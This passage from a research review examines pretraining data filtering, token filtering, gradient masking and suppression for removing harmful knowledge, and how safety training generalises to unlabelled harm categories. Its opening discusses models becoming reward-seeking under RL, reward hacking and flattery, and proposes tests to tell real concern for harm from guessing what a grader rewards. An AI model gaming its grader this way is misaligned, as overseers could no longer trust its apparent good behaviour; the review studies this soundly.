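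vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform, or its reasoning may have started out further from reward-seeking. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the original result, but it does show that RL won't always make a model noticeably more reward-seeking.

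Reward-seeking could also explain some of the success of training on beneficial traits, since a model good at guessing what a grader will reward may do well on alignment tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that reward hacking fell, which counts against this explanation. To rule it out, researchers would need tests in which good behaviour conflicts with what the grader appears to reward.

### An experiment to separate the rules

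A good experiment would remove one category of harm, such as kind C, from every stage of safety training, including the reward model's data and any written policy. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) is a useful template for the testing. It trains models to refuse one of five categories at a time, then reports the refusal rate for each of the others instead of one average. It also reports results with and without closely related categories, for example by adding biological weapons to the crime category.

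The test requests should fall into eight groups that vary in three ways: whether they are harmful, whether their topic appeared in training and whether their wording resembles the training examples. The most important comparison is between harmful and harmless requests about a topic missing from training, all in unfamiliar wording. If the assistant refuses 70% of requests for messages urging people to give up their medicine and 10% of ordinary questions about changing a prescription, harmfulness accounts for 60 percentage points. If the rates are 70% and 65%, it has mostly learned to avoid the subject of medicine. With 200 requests in each group, the standard error of the first difference would be about four points, small enough to tell these outcomes apart.

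Comparing responses to familiar and unfamiliar wording would show how much the assistant relies on particular words. Comparing responses to harmful requests on listed and missing topics would show how much it relies on the list, provided that people consider the harms about equally serious. An assistant is likely to use a mixture of all three rules, so these measurements would be more informative than trying to identify a single rule it has learned.

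None of this would distinguish an assistant that avoids harm from one that guesses what its grader would penalise. To tell them apart, researchers could follow Højmark and colleagues and teach one copy of the assistant that its grader objects to messages of kind C, and another that its grader approves of them. If the assistant cares about the harm, both copies should refuse at nearly the same rate. If the first copy refuses 70% of the time and the second 20%, most of the assistant's apparent concern for patients depends on what it believes about the grader.

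The hardest part would be making sure that C was missing. Internet text now includes many conversations in which chatbots refuse dangerous requests, so a model may have seen such refusals during pretraining even if its developer never provided any. A developer could run the experiment on a small model with carefully chosen pretraining data, but larger models may have a better concept of harm, so the result might not apply to them.

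## Filtering training data when some harm goes unlabelled

A developer can also remove harmful text from the pretraining data before safety training begins. Users can't easily get a model to explain something it never learned. But the developer has to decide which of several hundred million documents to remove, and usually starts from a collection of known harmful ones.

### A filter built from reference papers

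In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a language model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless facts. The questions come with a reference collection of 24,453 scientific papers.

Their full filter has three steps:

1. A language model reads the reference papers and picks out technical terms that are unlikely to appear in general text. The researchers drop any term that is too common in other biology papers, which leaves 6,178.
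2. A simple search flags every document that contains at least two of the terms. All other documents go into the training data without further checks.
3. A classifier reads the flagged documents and decides which ones to remove.

The paper's appendix specifies that the terms came from 15,231 of the reference papers, with others held back for testing.

A "strong" version of the filter skips the third step and removes everything the search flags. It removed 8.42% of about 410 million pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents in a shorter final stage of training on higher-quality text. A "weak" version uses the classifier in the final stage only, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

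O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The table shows how many questions the models answered correctly. A model that guessed would score 25% on either biology test. In the second test, the model rates each answer without seeing the others, so it has fewer clues to guess from.

| Training data | Targeted biology, multiple choice | Targeted biology, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
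|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Both filters removed most of the targeted knowledge with little or no loss of general ability. Even the version of the filter that used the most compute added less than 1% to the compute used for training. These results are strong evidence that filtering works on a subject when the developer has thousands of good examples of it.

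### What the filter's recall measures

The keyword list had a recall of 98.2% on a labelled test set, and 44.0% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The recall figure gives almost no indication of how well the list catches harmful text that differs from the reference papers.

Most of the relevant documents in the test were papers from the reference collection, or versions of those papers that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures and exams. O'Brien and colleagues took the rest from web documents the list had already flagged, so the list's recall on these had to be 100%. The published recall was 98.02% without the web documents and 98.21% with them, which is the increase we would expect if the list caught all 1,027 relevant web documents.

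Most of the web documents that the list flagged were harmless. A language model labelled about 75,000 of them and judged only 11% to be relevant. The classifier didn't fix all of these mistakes, partly because the researchers set it to remove any document with a score above about 1%. For example, it removed a news report on oil prices that mentioned a new Covid variant and an article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. In another version of the experiment, with the classifier's threshold at 50%, the filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

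O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure the filter's accuracy on the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. They infer from the models' low benchmark scores that the filter caught enough of the targeted text. That inference is reasonable for the knowledge the questions cover. But the reference collection includes papers that the benchmark's creators used to write the questions, so if those papers left out a kind of dangerous biology, the filter could pass text about it and the questions wouldn't reveal the problem.

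### How a keyword list passes kind C

Suppose a developer builds a similar list from documents about phishing (kind A) and refund scams (kind B). A document of either kind contains six of the listed terms on average. Documents of kind C, which encourage people to stop taking prescribed medicine, contain an average of 0.5. If the terms turn up independently, the chance that a document with an average of m terms contains fewer than two is

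(1 + m) × e^(−m).

This is 1.7% when m is 6 and 91% when m is 0.5. In the example corpus, the search would flag about 15,700 of the 16,000 documents of kinds A and B, but only about 360 of the 4,000 of kind C. A better classifier in the third step wouldn't catch the other 3,640, because it would never receive them. If the developer tested the list on held-out reference documents, the list's recall would be 98%.

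Filtering by technical terms limits false alarms, but dangerous text in plain language may not contain them. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the reference papers as lectures and exams to prepare the classifier for other styles of writing. This may well have helped with style, but the rewritten versions cover the same facts as the originals, so they don't solve the problem of finding kind C either. To find it, the developer would have to audit a random sample of the documents the filter passed.

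### Facts and tendencies

Filtering probably works better for some kinds of harm than for others. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

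O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, but not to precise knowledge. A model can learn a laboratory technique only from the few documents that describe it, but it can pick up rudeness almost anywhere. Their hypothesis fits the results so far.

If they are right, filtering wouldn't have prevented the GPT-4o problem, because nobody could remove all flattery from the internet. Kind C may be equally hard to filter out, because telling somebody to stop taking their medicine takes no rare knowledge. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer.

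### Removing tokens instead of documents

Filtering by whole documents is crude. Removing a long article because of one harmful paragraph also discards the rest, but keeping it lets the model learn from that paragraph. Even short passages can add up, as when GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used this example to argue for filtering individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while preserving related knowledge of biology. In one version of their method, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces each medical token in the input.

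Token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering for the same loss of medical knowledge. In the biggest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, the placeholder version of token filtering left a model predicting medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Document filtering left it predicting as well as one trained with about 1/30. The gap between the methods was smaller on multiple-choice medical exams, where both brought scores close to chance on at least one test.

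Because labelling medical text token by token would take people far too long, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features. One language model described each feature, and another picked out the medical ones. Rathi and Radford discarded those with unreliable descriptions, which left 600. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one at all and was next to a token already labelled medical. They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier that could process the whole training corpus with little compute.

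This method needs no labelled examples, but somebody still has to name the subject. A developer who asked for features related to phishing and refund scams wouldn't get features related to medication. However, the autoencoder had only about 16,000 features, and their descriptions didn't depend on any catalogue. A developer could read all the descriptions in much less time than a million documents, and might recognise a harm that nobody had thought to list.

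### Weak labels and missing labels

Rathi and Radford also found that token classifiers could improve on weak labels, which are cheap but often wrong, while document classifiers could not. One possible reason is that a document contains hundreds of tokens, so a token classifier sees many correct labels for similar words in similar contexts, whereas a document classifier gets only one label per document.

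This should help with missed examples, but only when some of the labels for a given kind of text are right. Suppose 30% of the tokens in medical passages have the wrong label, and the mistakes are random. A classifier that learns the proportions gives tokens in these passages a 70% chance of being medical, which is still above a cut-off of 50%. But if the labels cover every branch of medicine except cardiology, a classifier that can tell cardiology apart from the rest learns that cardiology text has a 0% chance of being medical.

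Rathi and Radford found that filtering is very sensitive to wrong labels, but that a low-quality classifier can still work well if the developer lowers its threshold and trains a large enough model. For an unlabelled category of harm, this works only if the classifier scores that category higher than ordinary text.

Another of their results bears on safety training. They trained several models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions. The model whose medical training tokens they had replaced with placeholders refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary questions. Their explanation is that the filtered model only had to distinguish subjects it had learned about from subjects it hadn't. If that is right, the benefit wouldn't extend to kind C when the filter lets it through,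 because C would be as familiar to the model as any other subject.

### Confining harmful knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

When a filter misses harmful text, the model learns from it as it would from any other text. *Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to limit the damage. Developers reserve a small part of the model for harmful knowledge, steer that knowledge there during training, and delete that part afterwards.

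Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, present an improved version called *selective gradient masking*. They motivate it partly by the errors of existing filters, citing a precision of 44% and a recall of 98% for O'Brien and colleagues' classifier, although those figures describe the keyword list. In one experiment, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer. The rest of the method depends on the label of each piece of text:

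| Training text | Change to normal training | Parameters that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | Block updates to the ordinary parameters | Reserved |
| Labelled acceptable | Switch off the reserved parameters | Ordinary |
| Unlabelled | None | Both |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

Unlabelled harmful text could change any parameter, but it tends to change the same ones as the labelled text. Suppose the reserved parameters have already learned from labelled phishing emails. They then contribute much of the model's prediction of an unlabelled phishing email, so they also receive much of the update. The more of the email they predict correctly, the less the ordinary parameters have left to learn from it.

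Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish playing the part of harm. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on both languages but left some of the Spanish unlabelled. With 20% of it unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the researchers deleted the reserved parameters, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of these two numbers *leakage*:

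965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.7%.

A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100%, because the model would learn from all of it. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when the researchers left up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models. The method made the model slightly worse at English. In a test with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was about as good as that of a model trained on filtered data, four-fifths of the way through training.

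If the same rates applied to the example corpus, a developer who labelled 80% of the documents of kinds A and B would leave 3,200 unlabelled. The final model would learn as much from these as it would from 16 to 64 documents in ordinary training.

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much each language changed each set of parameters. Relative to their size, the reserved parameters changed much more in response to Spanish than to English, as the explanation predicts. But the ordinary parameters changed by fairly similar amounts for both languages. They conclude that the direction of the changes probably matters as well as the size, so they don't yet fully understand why the method works.

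### Spanish as a test of missed examples

The bilingual experiment probably provides little evidence about missing categories, because the unlabelled Spanish consisted of missed examples. Shilov and colleagues describe it only as a percentage of all the Spanish text and mention no selection by topic. All the Spanish text was machine-translated from simple stories, so the unlabelled part must have closely resembled the labelled part.

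To test how the method handles a missing category, researchers could label the Spanish stories and add unlabelled stories in another language. French shares many words with Spanish, so the model might store part of what it learns from French stories in the reserved parameters. This is less likely with Japanese stories. Kind C could resemble either case. With 1% leakage, its 4,000 documents would teach the model as much as 40 normally would, while 100% leakage would make the method no better than a filter that missed C entirely.

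In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They used labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which were imperfect because articles about medicine or chemistry also contain biology. The table shows how much of its training each model effectively lost in each subject. A loss of 95% means that an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the computing power could do as well in that subject.

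| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Remove related articles too | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models have negative values for general knowledge because they spent the computing power they saved on other articles.

In this test, a very broad filter did little to catch unlabelled harmful text. Removing all the related articles barely reduced the model's knowledge of biology any further, and it badly damaged the model's knowledge of the related subjects. Gradient masking worked better on biology, cutting the equivalent training from 5% to 1%, but it damaged knowledge of medicine and chemistry much more than simply removing the biology articles did. The tendency that draws unlabelled biology into the reserved parameters probably draws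 in some acceptable text too.

The Wikipedia experiment comes closer to testing a missing category, because the biology in a medical article can differ from the biology in a biology article. However, the researchers measured knowledge of biology on articles from the labelled category, so they didn't test whether the model had forgotten the biology that appears only in other kinds of article.

Shilov and colleagues expect ordinary filters to need greater accuracy as models grow, because larger models can learn from fewer examples. Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective with size, but they compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. The two claims are compatible, because a large filtered model can be further behind its unfiltered counterpart than a small one is and still have more medical knowledge than the small one. A developer who worries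 about absolute levels of dangerous knowledge therefore can't assume that increasing a model's size will make up for what a filter misses.

### Teaching an image generator what not to draw

Image generators have the same problem when their training data contains unlabelled images that developers don't want them to imitate. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2025) address it with PU learning in *Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation*.

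A *diffusion model* learns to generate images by removing noise. During training, the developer adds random noise to an image, and the model predicts the noise. The model's average squared error on image x is ℓ(x). Training on an image lowers this error and makes the model more likely to generate similar images.

For an unwanted image, the developer wants the error to be high. Simply maximising it would fail, because it has no upper limit and training would push it towards infinity. Takahashi and colleagues avoid this by treating e^(−ℓ(x)) as the probability that an image is acceptable. The loss is then

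ℓ(x) for an acceptable image, and −ln(1 − e^(−ℓ(x))) for an unwanted one.

If the error on an unwanted image is 0.1, its loss is 2.35, and training strongly pushes the error up. Once the error reaches 3, the loss is only 0.05, so raising the error further barely lowers the loss.

They put these two losses into the non-negative PU risk, which uses the labelled unwanted images to subtract the effect of unwanted images among the unlabelled ones. In their tests, one in 11 unlabelled images was unwanted. The table shows the share of generated images that a separate classifier flagged as unwanted. In the middle column, training used the labelled unwanted images but treated all unlabelled ones as acceptable.

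| Acceptable images | Ordinary training | Unlabelled treated as acceptable | PU method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even digits (odd unwanted) | 9.6% | 9.2% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10 vehicles (animals unwanted) | 23.8% | 24.0% | 15.8% |
| STL10 vehicles (animals unwanted) | 17.6% | 17.8% | 5.6% |
| Men's faces (women's unwanted) | 13.4% | 13.2% | 2.7% |
| Women's faces (men's unwanted) | 9.5% | 9.3% | 5.8% |

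Labelled unwanted images barely helped when training treated the unlabelled ones as acceptable. The PU method clearly helped in every test. The CIFAR-10 result may look slightly worse than it should because the classifier that judged those images was wrong about 4% of the time.

The effect on image quality was mixed, although Takahashi and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't compromise it. On a standard measure for which lower is better, the score for women's faces worsened from 30.5 to 39.1, while the score for a pretrained model that they adapted to CIFAR-10 vehicles improved from 26.7 to 19.0.

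The method needs an estimate of the class prior. The true value was 9.1%, but on CIFAR-10 vehicles, estimates between 15% and 20% gave the best results. Kiryo and colleagues had similarly found that an overestimate can help a PU classifier.

The labelled and unlabelled unwanted images came from the same class in each test, so the unlabelled ones were also missed examples. If kind C were a missing category, the PU risk would count it as acceptable, just as it does for a classifier. This is worse for a generator, because it would learn to produce C. If a million training images had the same make-up as the example corpus and the method worked perfectly on A and B, 4,000 of the remaining 984,000 images would be of kind C. The model would then generate roughly 4,000 images of kind C per million.

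### Training against part of a subject

Filtering keeps a model from learning the removed text, but developers can also use that text to train the model against a subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried this with medicine. They used a classifier to rank documents by how medical they were, removed the highest-ranked ones, which contained 20% of all the tokens, and trained the model on the rest. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they added one step of *gradient ascent* on the most medical of the removed documents, which contained 5% of the tokens. This step changes the model's parameters to make those documents less predictable.

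The table shows how much the loss on correct answers to test questions increased compared with an unfiltered model, for models with about 1 billion parameters. A higher number means less knowledge. *Unlearning* here means a standard method for removing knowledge after pretraining.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
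| Document filtering, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

Suppression weakened the model's medical knowledge well beyond the documents Glarou and Jaggi used for suppression. The model got worse at answering medical exam questions and at predicting the text of research papers from PubMed, a database of medical literature, though neither was in the suppression data. Fine-tuning on medical papers eventually reversed this loss, but it took about 20 times as much text as was needed after document filtering alone.

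This is the most encouraging result so far for harm that nobody labelled, because it shows that training against some documents can affect others. But the most medical 5% of a large web corpus probably includes text from most branches of medicine, so the exam questions may have covered subjects the model had already seen during suppression. Glarou and Jaggi say they didn't systematically vary the suppression data, so the effect of missed subdomains remains unresolved. They also note that the filtering classifier sorted some of their test documents, so those tests may share its blind spots.

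The results for biology suggest that suppression may not generalise far beyond its target. Compared with document filtering alone, it raised the loss by 2.82 for medicine but only 0.15 for biology. This selectivity helps a developer who wants to keep biology, but it also means suppression might have little effect on a missing category that is no closer to the catalogued harms than biology is to medicine. Ordinary training also continued to teach the model biology between suppression steps, and it would likewise teach the model from any harmful text the filter had missed.

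Researchers could test this by pretending that their classifier doesn't recognise cardiology. They would leave the cardiology text in the training data, exclude it from the suppression data and suppress the rest of medicine. They would then compare the model's knowledge of cardiology with that of a model trained on the same data without suppression. The same design would work for selective gradient masking, with cardiology unlabelled and the rest of medicine labelled. Cardiology shares many drugs and symptoms with other branches of medicine, so they should repeat the test with a more distinct branch, such as dentistry, to see how quickly the effect fades as the overlap shrinks.
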